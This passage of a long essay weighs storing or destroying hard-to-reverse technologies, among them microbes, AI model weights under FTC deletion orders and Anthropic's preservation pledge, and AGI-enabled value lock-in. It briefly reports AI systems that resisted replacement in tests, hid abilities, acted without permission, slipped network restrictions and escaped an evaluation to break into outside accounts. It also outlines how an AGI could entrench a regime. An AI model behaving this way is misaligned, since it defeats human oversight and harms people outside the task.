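Suppose the consortium misses its ten-year review. On the earlier figures for a perfect test and an escape, and ignoring storage costs, destruction is the better default if a neglected freezer has more than a 3 per cent chance of an escape before anyone returns. If there is only an even chance that anyone ever will return, that threshold falls to 1.5 per cent. Neglect is much less dangerous for a closed reactor with its fuel removed, so the default there could reasonably be to leave it standing.

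But destruction is a poor default if it depends on the same people who missed the review. If they have left or run out of money, nobody will destroy the cultures. The consortium could pay a separate firm in advance to destroy them unless the firm receives a signed renewal by a certain date. The firm could then destroy the microbe because a letter was lost, so the contract should include a warning and a grace period.

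South Carolina obtained a different kind of default through a 2002 federal law that set deadlines for the fuel plant. If the Department of Energy missed them, it would owe up to $100 million a year until the plant reached its target or the department began removing plutonium from the state at a set rate. The penalty did not get the plant built, but when the president halted dilution in 2025, he exempted the department's obligations to South Carolina. The promise to South Carolina, which had standing to claim payment, seems to have lasted better than the programme itself, although this is only one case.

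Long storage needs staff and money for decades, and both are hard to guarantee. The 2020 National Academies committee thought the dilution plan would need steady funding from Congress and trained workers for at least 30 years, and doubted that better planning alone would find enough qualified staff. It also warned that the plan depended on a single repository, which accidents in 2014 had closed for a long period. In 2025, a policy change halted most of the work.

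The oldest American store of high-level waste shows the problems caused by putting off these decisions. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, began storing liquid waste in 1944, apparently with no definite plan for what to do with it later. The storage facilities have since deteriorated, and Bergen describes cleaning up some 40 years' worth of this waste as tremendously complex and expensive.

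## Software and AI models, which can be copied

Plutonium, virus samples and closed reactors are physical things that a custodian can count and guard. An AI model is a computer file that mainly contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anybody who has the weights, the model's design, a program that does the calculations and suitable computers can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

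### Storing and stealing a file

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model for the public costs far more than storing it. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company retires its old Claude models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served. It calls keeping the retired models' weights a small, low-cost step.

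Cheap storage strengthens the case for keeping a model only slightly. Suppose a developer holds a model with the same prospects as the consortium's microbe, and an escape would again cost 1,000. With a perfect test and free storage, the developer could accept a risk of escape of about 0.30 per cent a year, compared with 0.28 per cent for the consortium, which had to pay for its freezer. The risk of escape matters more than the cost of storage, and a file is easier to take than a frozen culture.

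A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a custodian who inspects the file cannot tell whether it has been copied. The consortium can at least count its vials, although a careful thief might take only a drop and grow more. If the chance of an unnoticed theft is 1 per cent each year, the chance that someone else has the model after ten years is nearly 10 per cent. If someone does, deleting the original will not make the model unavailable, and the custodian will not know that.

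The alarm therefore has to detect copying, and copying has to be slow enough for someone to respond. If the only connection out of the building carries one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes out takes 23 days. This limit helps against a thief on the network but does not stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive.

Backup copies protect a model against fire and faulty disks, but each one gives thieves another target. Encryption reduces this risk by scrambling the file so that only someone with the key can read it. The custodian can keep encrypted copies in several places and divide the key among keyholders, as with the freezer's three locks. Destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies useless at once, unless someone has kept a readable one.

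### Deletion that outsiders cannot check

WHO's witnesses could watch CDC destroy the smallpox vials from Maryland. Witnesses could also watch an engineer delete a model, but they would see only one copy being deleted. Others might remain on a backup disk or with a contractor, and the developer might have forgotten them, as the American government forgot its vials.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has nevertheless ordered companies to delete models built on data that it said they had wrongly obtained or used. To confirm the deletions, it relies mainly on sworn statements from the companies. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, whose Ever app collected users' photos and videos, gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly from those users' biometric information. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the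 photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The order also let the FTC interview staff who agreed to it and demand further reports within ten days. Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC promised to publish that report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The one exception to deletion was for material that the law required Everalbum to keep, such as evidence for a pending lawsuit, and Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. A model ordered destroyed could therefore stay in storage for years, but Everalbum had to delete it and swear to that within 30 days of the legal duty ending.

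The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, dealt more directly with copies. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images it had used for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days it had to identify all other recipients of this material, apart from government bodies, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. The order also barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. The deletion was permanent, but Rite Aid could use a new system once the ban ended. Like Everalbum, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

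The FTC has used similar terms elsewhere. According to the FTC, a court approved a settlement in March 2022 requiring the companies behind Kurbo, a programme for tracking food, weight and activity, to destroy work built on data they had illegally collected from children. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the terms, which again covered models and algorithms and required a sworn statement within 90 days.

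A sworn statement is most credible when a lie might be discovered and the company would lose more from discovery than it could gain from keeping the model. A former employee might report a hidden copy, and an officer who lied could be prosecuted. A sworn statement is probably enough from a chain of pharmacies. It would be much weaker evidence from a developer whose model was worth billions, or from a foreign government that no American court could punish.

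Deletion may also come late. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the facial-recognition company received the photos from the dating site in 2014, without the users' knowledge. In April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and said that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The agency's settlement was with OkCupid and Match Group, and Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes it as a ban on misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data. Deleting the models stopped Clarifai from using them again, but it could not undo anything people had done with them in the previous twelve years.

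### Training a deleted model again

A developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps its training data and programs can pay for the computing again and train a similar model, much like the consortium after it has burned its cultures and kept its notebooks. Retraining would probably cost less than the original project, because the developer would not have to repeat the failed experiments.

The cost of training may also fall with time. Suppose training a model of a certain ability costs €100 million today and the price halves every year. After five years it would cost about €3 million. The developer could then reverse a deletion cheaply, but many organisations that can't afford to train such a model today could also do so.

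The second model would not be the same as the first. Training normally begins with random numbers and takes its examples in a random order, so a new run produces different weights unless the developer has recorded every detail. The new model might do the same work equally well but behave differently in unusual situations. A researcher who wanted to know why the first model had deceived people could no longer examine it. Of Sunstein's two kinds of loss, retraining reverses most of the loss of flexibility but not the loss of the particular model that the developer destroyed.

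An order can make retraining harder by also covering the data. Everalbum had to delete some of its photos along with its models, and for products offered in the United States it needed users' express consent before training face recognition on their biometric information again. But the order wasn't meant to make the technology unavailable, and the company's engineers could still use what they had learned.

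### Release that nobody can recall

A developer can give people access to a model hosted on its own computers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. The developer can easily withdraw and restore access to a hosted model. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought it back after users protested (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*).

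A developer that regrets publishing weights can take down the download page and change the licence, but it cannot remove the file from other people's computers. It could ask them to delete their copies, as the FTC required Rite Aid to do. If each person who downloaded the model were 99 per cent likely to comply, the chance that every copy would disappear would be about 37 per cent with 100 people and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. A single remaining copy is enough to make more. Published gene sequences are equally hard to withdraw, but a person who has one must still build the virus, while model weights need only computers to run.

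People who hold the weights can also alter the model, including its safety restrictions, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. If several parties hold a model, it matters little which of them publishes it, because one release makes it available to everyone.

This permanence also has benefits, because researchers who have downloaded a model can keep studying it after its developer has retired it or gone out of business. Open release therefore keeps a model from being lost for good, but the developer permanently loses control over it. The developer has to judge which loss matters more for that model.

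A developer can often learn a lot about a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. If a model has the same odds and payoffs as the microbe, publishing its weights has an expected value of −110. If the developer instead offers it as a service, and a harmful model would do only 20 worth of damage before being withdrawn, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16. The developer could still publish the weights later if the model proved beneficial. Starting with a service is better in this calculation only if harm shows up early and stops when the service ends, and a single very large accident would meet neither condition.

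Other developers can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* links to the company's work against illicit distillation, which the company says it has reduced by more than 90 per cent. Withdrawing or deleting the hosted model does not remove abilities that others have already copied this way.

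### Not released, not run and locked away

News reports often say that a company has "pulled" or "retired" a model without making clear what the company can still do with it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, September 2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model completed complex tasks better than before but was less reliable in explaining what it had done. It also sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

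OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, and the work might shape later versions of GPT-6. The company could therefore still use GPT-6.1 Astra, though the public could not. In the terms used for the microbe, OpenAI had declined one kind of use and continued with another.

OpenAI had separately paused training, evaluation and other runs in which its most capable systems used tools. It did so after an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. The pause applied whether or not the public had access to the models. Pausing a model does not by itself control who can copy it or start it again.

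To lock a model away as securely as a culture in a guarded freezer, the custodian has to find every copy, remove the copies from computers in everyday use, and prevent any one person from restoring them alone.

| State of the model | What its developer can still do | What reversing the decision takes |
|---|---|---|
| Not released | run it, study it and train it further | opening it to the public |
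| Not run | copy it, move it or restart it | starting the program |
| Locked away | use it only if the keyholders agree | the keyholders' consent and some delay |
| Deleted | train a similar model, if the data and programs survive | most of the cost of training |

A model can do harm before anyone releases or steals it. Digital Trends also describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A promise not to release a model would not prevent such an accident during testing, but not running the model would. Locking the model away would also make theft harder.

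The word "retired" can be just as misleading. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its website, and on request to people who connect to it through their own software. The company chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise to keep other retired models available.

### Keeping models so that wrongs can be put right

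In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid permanently ruling out any options and to be able to make old models available again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as more than he had seen from any other AI laboratory.

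Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping retired models instead of deleting them. Some users prefer particular old models, and researchers can still learn from them. The third reason is that keeping them may make models safer. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when the testers left it no acceptable way to resist. Anthropic hopes models will have less reason to misbehave if retirement no longer means deletion. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic therefore also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the records, though it does not promise to do what they ask.

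The moral reason for preserving AI systems comes from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), which tentatively recommends storing enough information about the most advanced systems for later generations to reconstruct them and improve their existence. Bostrom and Shulman think it is unclear whether present AI systems are conscious. If a developer may be wronging a system without knowing it, deleting the system would remove any chance of making amends.

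They would prefer a developer to save the complete state of every running copy when it stops. If that costs too much, the developer should save what it needs to reconstruct that state exactly, including the trained model, its training data, the random starting values and everything users typed. Failing that, it should save enough to make a close replica. They suggest that a developer might spend on storage something like 0.1 per cent of what it spends running the system.

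The proposal also deals with a conflict between safety and fairness. A developer may have to restrict a dangerous system now, even if this harms any interests it has. Bostrom and Shulman argue that preserving the system would let people put safety first and compensate it later, once that is safe. This option value is unusual because part of the benefit goes to the stored system.

It is doubtful that keeping a model's weights would be enough. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, compares weights to a person's DNA. If somebody preserved your DNA and later used it to create happy people, you would not survive as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for your suffering. Weights hold most of a model's psychology, which DNA does not, but the post argues that even an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy would not let you survive. The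 being that matters might be a single conversation, or the copy running on a particular machine, and saving the weights would preserve neither. Saving every machine would be far too expensive. Bostrom and Shulman's fuller version partly answers this objection because it would record each copy's final state, but whether restarting from that record counts as survival is still an open question.

The safety objection is more pressing. Haggstrom imagines that people discover, months after a model's launch, that it can help build biological weapons. He expects such surprises because a capable model may hide its abilities during tests. The developer would need to shut the model down quickly, and if it kept the weights, a thief might steal them or an AI might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and that it should not have made the promise because the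 case is plausible. He also rejects preservation as a way to keep models from misbehaving, because he thinks a developer should never deploy a model it has to placate.

This argument is hypothetical, with no evidence of an actual theft, but it exposes a real tension in Anthropic's reasoning. A promise never to delete a model preserves the option of using it later but gives up the option of destroying it. Meditations on Digital Minds finds the concern fairly compelling and prefers a promise with exceptions for safety, which it also thinks people would find easier to believe.

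The objection counts less against preservation in general. A model that serves the public must run on many connected machines, so keeping one encrypted copy offline should carry a smaller risk of theft than the developer accepted while the model was in use. In Haggstrom's case, however, the new discovery increases the harm a theft would do. If it makes an escape a hundred times as harmful, the developer can accept only about a hundredth of the risk it could accept before, and moving the file offline may not reduce the risk that far.

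A reader replying to Haggstrom suggested keeping such a model in a guarded facility with no outside connection, where researchers could study how the danger arose. The reader also suggested setting a date for its permanent deletion. This would let people learn from the model in the near future and limit the time a thief has to reach it. But unless the people in charge had decided by that date whether they owed the model anything, deletion would end any chance of compensating it.

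## Lock-in and the long-term future

In most of the cases so far, a decision became hard to reverse because something was lost, such as a virus, a file, or the last designer who knew which approximations to trust. A technology can also become permanent because people use it. Lock-in means that a society, or some feature of it, has become very hard to change for a very long time. People use the word for an awkward keyboard layout that persists because nobody wants to learn another, and for a government that no later generation could remove. Fear of such a government motivates much of the philosophical writing in favour of keeping options open.

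### How use makes a technology hard to change

Collingridge's dilemma, discussed earlier in connection with nuclear power, is that people learn what a technology does only once it has become hard to change. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct.

A frozen microbe stays easy to control for as long as the freezer works, but during storage the consortium can learn only what laboratory tests show. If damage to pipes first appears after ten years of use at sea, the consortium will discover it when the microbe is already hard to control, however long it waited before using it.

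The economist Brian Arthur described how use can fix a technology in place even if nobody intends it. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, put numbers to his model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order, some of whom naturally prefer A and others B. Each buyer gets 0.8 from the preferred technology or 0.2 from the other, plus 0.01 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. This bonus exists because a widely used technology tends to have more accessories and more people who understand it. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

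0.2 + 0.01 × (buyers of A) > 0.8 + 0.01 × (buyers of B)

which happens as soon as A leads by more than 60. If A has 530 buyers and B has 469, A gives this person 5.50 and B gives 5.49. From then on everybody buys A, and its lead only grows.

Neither technology is better in this example, and A wins because slightly more of its admirers happened to arrive early. If buyers are equally likely to prefer either one, chance alone will eventually produce a lead of more than 60, after about 3,700 buyers on average. If each earlier buyer added a bonus of only 0.005, lock-in would require a lead of more than 120, which would take about 14,600 buyers on average. This fits the simulations, in which halving the bonus often prevented lock-in among 10,000 buyers.

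Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then waited until A had two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers, and made B ten times as attractive in itself and A a tenth as attractive. None of the lock-ins broke. People who preferred B now got 8 from it instead of 0.8, but a lead of about 800 buyers is enough to outweigh that, and A already has that lead when it holds two thirds of a market of 2,400.

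Arthur's result depends a good deal on buyers responding to very small advantages. When simulated buyers could not notice a difference smaller than 5 per cent of the market, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 60 is less than 5 per cent of a market of more than 1,200 people, so these buyers overlook it and follow their own taste. The effect was much the same when buyers refused to switch for a gain of less than 5 per cent.

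Arthur's example was the video recorder. As VHS gained ground on its rival Betamax, shops had less reason to stock Betamax tapes, which gave the remaining customers a reason to switch. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, add the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout kept the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming, and people still use it on computers, which don't have that problem. Economists disagree about whether the market is stuck with a worse layout. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a lock-in between a market and a technology can break when a third force, such as politics, acts on both. For example, a government can ban a fuel or impose a standard without having to persuade each buyer.

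Ordinary lock-in therefore tends to last until someone powerful enough to end it thinks the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. The larger fear is of a technology that would leave nobody outside the regime with that power.

### Values and rulers that might never change

The philosopher William MacAskill brought this fear to a wide audience with his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) recounts one of MacAskill's examples, China, where many schools of philosophy once competed but the culture had become much harder to change by the time of the Song dynasty. MacAskill thinks that the whole world is now in such a period of competition and that advanced AI could end it. A single set of values, good or bad, would then guide everyone with power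 from that point on, which he calls value lock-in.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have worked out how this might happen in a paper on AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. MacAskill summarises their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group concerned with the arrival of such systems. Suppose that one state or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It would:

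1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal;
2. put the AGI in charge of the country, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones;
3. keep copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all;
4. reload the original AGI from time to time to check whether the systems now in charge still have the same goals.

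Earlier regimes could not keep consulting their founders, because founders die and their successors reinterpret what they wrote. MacAskill compares consulting a reloaded AGI to the Supreme Court conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly. The plan relies on the fact that a copied model works exactly as well as the original. It also requires engineers who can reliably give an AGI a particular goal.

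MacAskill adds other routes to lock-in. Rulers might never die if medicine stopped ageing or if they ran as software, so they would not have to hand power to a generation with different ideas. People who could design the preferences of their children and their machines could pass on their own preferences unchanged. A dictator whose subjects were designed to support the regime would have little need for secret police. Individuals might also lock in their own beliefs by editing their minds, for example to make a religious faith immune to evidence.

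Meanwhile, the usual causes of upheaval might disappear. New inventions would stop disrupting society once people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Conquest would end if one power ruled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that every power could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, so whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely.

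A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how fast the leaders' risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, however long the period, their chance of surviving ten periods is about 35 per cent, and they will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves each time, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* argues that a group with repeated opportunities to take a hard-to-reverse step will eventually take one. That argument assumes that the chance of the event never falls below some fixed level, so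 it does not apply to leaders whose risk of losing power keeps halving.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define "lock-in" as an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This is looser than the word suggests, since it doesn't require a state that nobody could leave. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because some of the cases that matter most to him involve rulers who could change course but never will. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. These estimates are his own judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

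### Doubts about permanent lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to the book and doubts that living for ever would make anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet they often change their values a great deal. Software does not age, but it stops working properly unless people keep repairing it. Immortality would not give anyone power over others either, since immortals could compete with one another. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else and taking over, which Hanson thinks unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

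Storing the original answers part of this objection, since cities drift from their founders' aims partly because nobody can consult the founders. But checking against the original only reveals drift, and somebody must still want to correct it and be able to. A constitution also has to cover situations its writers never imagined, and an AGI that a regime reloaded after a thousand years would have to make sense of a world it wasn't trained for.

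Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and so gives little support for the claim that society is still malleable. He also disputes the link between technology and uniform values. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones, and rival powers use the same weapons for opposite ends. His best objection is to a premise of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the lasting institution and let it defend itself. He thinks it utopian to expect anything so close to world peace.

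MacAskill's later essay does not depend on this agreement. He thinks AI's abilities may grow so fast that a small lead turns into decisive superiority, and that one country or alliance could then impose its institutions on the rest. A single state could also fix its own regime in place and keep its share of power. This answers Schliesser's objection, but the argument now relies more heavily on explosive growth in AI, which is disputed. The blog Cold Takes had also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. *Weak point in "most important century"*, by the same writer, lists this among the weakest parts of the case and calls the main discussion of it hand-wavy.

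Every past regime and creed has changed or ended, but that does not settle whether lock-in could be permanent, because every past ruler was mortal and had to govern through people who could think for themselves. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but still comes to rest. The comparison shows only that a long period of upheaval can end in a permanent state, and gives no reason to expect one soon. A modest probability of permanent lock-in seems reasonable, and even that matters because the consequences could last so long.

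Even without lasting rulers, people might not choose their future. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition brought about some of the most important changes in history, such as the rise of agriculture, without anyone choosing them. Competition could again lead to a future that almost nobody would have picked. Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent this apart from a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. MacAskill lists world government and strong defence among the things that could make lock-in permanent. It will therefore be hard to gain the power to stop unwanted change without also creating the power to stop all change.

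### The argument from moral uncertainty

Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should protect humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted a more specific proposal, the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill's book suggests that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before people settle on a set of values or spread across the stars. The reasoning can be set out in five premises:

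1. People today may be badly wrong about what matters.
2. Later people may understand it better.
3. Those later people will be willing and able to act on what they understand.
4. Some of the choices open today would leave them unable to.
5. Avoiding those choices costs less than the chance of correction is worth.

If all of these are true, people today should avoid the choices that their successors could not undo.

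The premise that people today may be wrong has good historical support. *Viatopia* points out that every generation has had people who were confident they knew what a perfect society would be like, and that their descendants found obvious faults in those visions. This kind of error is more fundamental than the consortium's ignorance about its microbe. The consortium valued a beneficial release at 100 and a harmful one at −200, and it was unsure only which it would get. If it is also unsure about morality, those values may be wrong. For example, it may have counted the damage to cables and pipes but given no weight to the suffering of fish.

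The formula for option value still works if the unknown truth includes moral truth, but people would have to learn how much fish matter through argument and reflection rather than experiments on a frozen culture. They could do much of that thinking whether or not the microbe still existed. Storing it would let them act on the answer. For many technologies, moral uncertainty is therefore a weaker reason to keep the object than ordinary scientific uncertainty, unless the object's own interests might matter, as Bostrom and Shulman suspect is true of some AI systems.

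MacAskill doubts that even human extinction would leave the universe empty, though it looks like the clearest example of a choice that leaves later people unable to act. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation on Earth eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at about half. On those figures, our part of the universe would stay empty in at most about one case in four. In the other cases, human extinction would change who makes the later decisions, and preventing it is worthwhile only if humans would decide better than whoever replaced them.

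*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's view that people should push for open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is going to happen anyway, but that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better. The argument is therefore also not a case for making sure that good values win. Preferring to avoid lock-in makes sense only if people who keep the question open will answer it better than those who would settle it now. Waiting can also have large downsides, which is a separate difficulty.

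### Whether later deciders will be better

The consortium's calculation assumed that whoever holds the microbe in ten years will look at the evidence and follow it. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that the later custodian releases the microbe regardless. Such a release is worth −110 on average, as it would be today, while a decision that follows a perfect test is worth 30. Storage is then worth

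(1 − q) × 30 + q × (−110) = 30 − 140q

The consortium would do better to destroy the microbe now if q is above 30 ÷ 140, or about 21 per cent. At 10 per cent storage is still worth 16, and at 50 per cent it is worth −40. The threshold depends on the other figures:

| What the consortium assumes | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|
| Perfect test, as above | 21% |
| Test that is right 90% of the time | 11% |
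| Perfect test, but a reckless release is worth −1,000, like an escape | 3% |
| Perfect test, and the microbe is 60% likely to be beneficial | 75% |

The threshold also limits how long it makes sense to wait. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a reckless custodian will take over for good, q reaches 21 per cent after 24 years. At that rate, a consortium can accept the risk of storage if it expects its answer in ten years, but not if it expects to need a century. Overly timid custodians do much less damage. If they refuse to release even a beneficial microbe, the result is worth 0, the same as burning the cultures at the start. Before choosing storage, the consortium should therefore ask mainly how likely its successors are to be reckless.

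One reason for optimism comes from economics. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses the idea that people's satisfaction has the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra pound that people spend on themselves brings less satisfaction than the one before, while satisfaction from moral aims keeps rising at about the same rate. People who became rich enough would then spend nearly all of any further wealth on moral aims, even if they cared about them only slightly. If technology makes later people enormously rich, most of the world's resources might serve moral aims.

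The paper rejects this as a guarantee, with good reason. Some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies like stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Wealth also makes people better able to act on their values but doesn't by itself correct them, so those who do spend their fortunes on moral aims may pursue the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

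Rulers with secure power may be especially poor learners. A dictator might find out what is right and not care, or he could avoid finding out because he suspected that the knowledge would change his aims. MacAskill adds that people who seize power are more likely than others to be cruel or narcissistic, and that a dictator never has to defend his views against opponents. Even without a dictator, people who design the next generation's preferences may stop the moral progress that comes from young people forming their own ideas. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. If he is right, centuries of further reflection would be less useful than MacAskill hopes.

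These reasons to distrust some later deciders do not show that today's deciders are any better. A consortium that burns its cultures because it distrusts its successors is relying on its own estimate that the microbe is probably harmful. The consortium could also lower q by choosing the custodian carefully. If releasing the microbe requires the consent of two custodians, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that both are is 4 per cent. As with the freezer's locks, this works only if the same change of government would not make both reckless.

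### The futures that most need correcting

A stronger objection is that bad futures tend to have bad decision-makers. It comes up mainly in debates about human extinction. Someone unsure whether the future will be good or bad might still want to prevent extinction, because later people can always end civilisation but nobody can restart it after extinction. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that this reasoning fails in exactly the worlds where things go very badly, because the people living in them are very unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to reflect carefully and put things right. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, defends the same position.

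Simple figures show how much depends on this. Let a good future be worth 100 and a bad one −100, with equal chances, and let k be the share of bad futures whose inhabitants would correct them enough to bring their value up to 0. Continuing is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − k) × 100 = 50k

The option is worth 50 if people would correct every bad future (k = 1) and 5 if they would correct one in ten (k = 0.1). The estimate of k has to be for futures that are already going badly, because in many of them the trouble is that the people in charge do not want to change anything. People's general willingness to correct mistakes is therefore the wrong basis for the estimate.

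Defenders of option value can reply that a future can go wrong without tyranny. People might do great harm out of ignorance, for example by mistreating animals or machines that they do not believe can suffer. They might well stop if they learned the truth, so k could be quite high in those futures. And no one can be sure enough about distant societies to set k at exactly zero. The option therefore has some value, but other considerations could outweigh a value as small as 5, and people who appeal to option value often write as if k were close to 1.

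Another reply is that k depends partly on what people do now. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests spreading power among the institutions that will govern AGI, encouraging moral debate before any lock-in, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators away from the design of lasting institutions. These measures would make later correction more likely. But accepting this reply means accepting much of the objection, because preserving civilisation is then not enough to preserve a useful option.

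The objection also applies to some technologies much more than to others. A tyrant who held the plastic-eating microbe could do damage with it, but it would not help him stay in power, and whoever replaced him could still change the policy. A system that watched every citizen and reported disloyalty would help him stay in power, and the people who wanted to stop him from misusing it might be in prison. A group that stores such a system "until we know more" is relying on later correction in the case where correction is least likely. It should therefore require a much lower q for a technology that protects its owner from opponents than for one that does not.

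### What using, storing and destroying can each lock in

People most often fear that using a powerful technology will cause lock-in. MacAskill expects governments in a period of rapid technological change to build tools such as widespread surveillance, partly to prevent disasters such as biological attacks. A government could build these tools for good reasons, and years later they could make it impossible to vote that government out.

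*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which everyone knows the price in advance. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent for ever. The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

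change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if people do avoid it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean acting and not acting. Suppose a world government would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 1 but lower the value of the future from 100 to 95. The change is then (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4, so the world should refuse the government. Bostrom once proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and under that rule the world should accept it.

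The example assumes that the 5 per cent loss is permanent. If later people could dissolve the world government after a century, the loss would affect only a very small part of the future, and creating the government would probably be right. The governments in the example should therefore spend at least as much effort on making the world government easy to dissolve as on deciding whether to create it. They might fail, since those who run a world government would have little reason to dissolve it and no rival state to pressure them.

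Storing a powerful technology can also concentrate power, even if nobody ever uses it. A custodian with the only copy can learn from it and threaten to use it, while others cannot. The smallpox stocks are a mild example, since the rest of the World Health Assembly cannot make the two custodians destroy them. If a stored system gave its owner a military or economic advantage, the custodian's lead might keep growing until other states had no say in what happened to the system.

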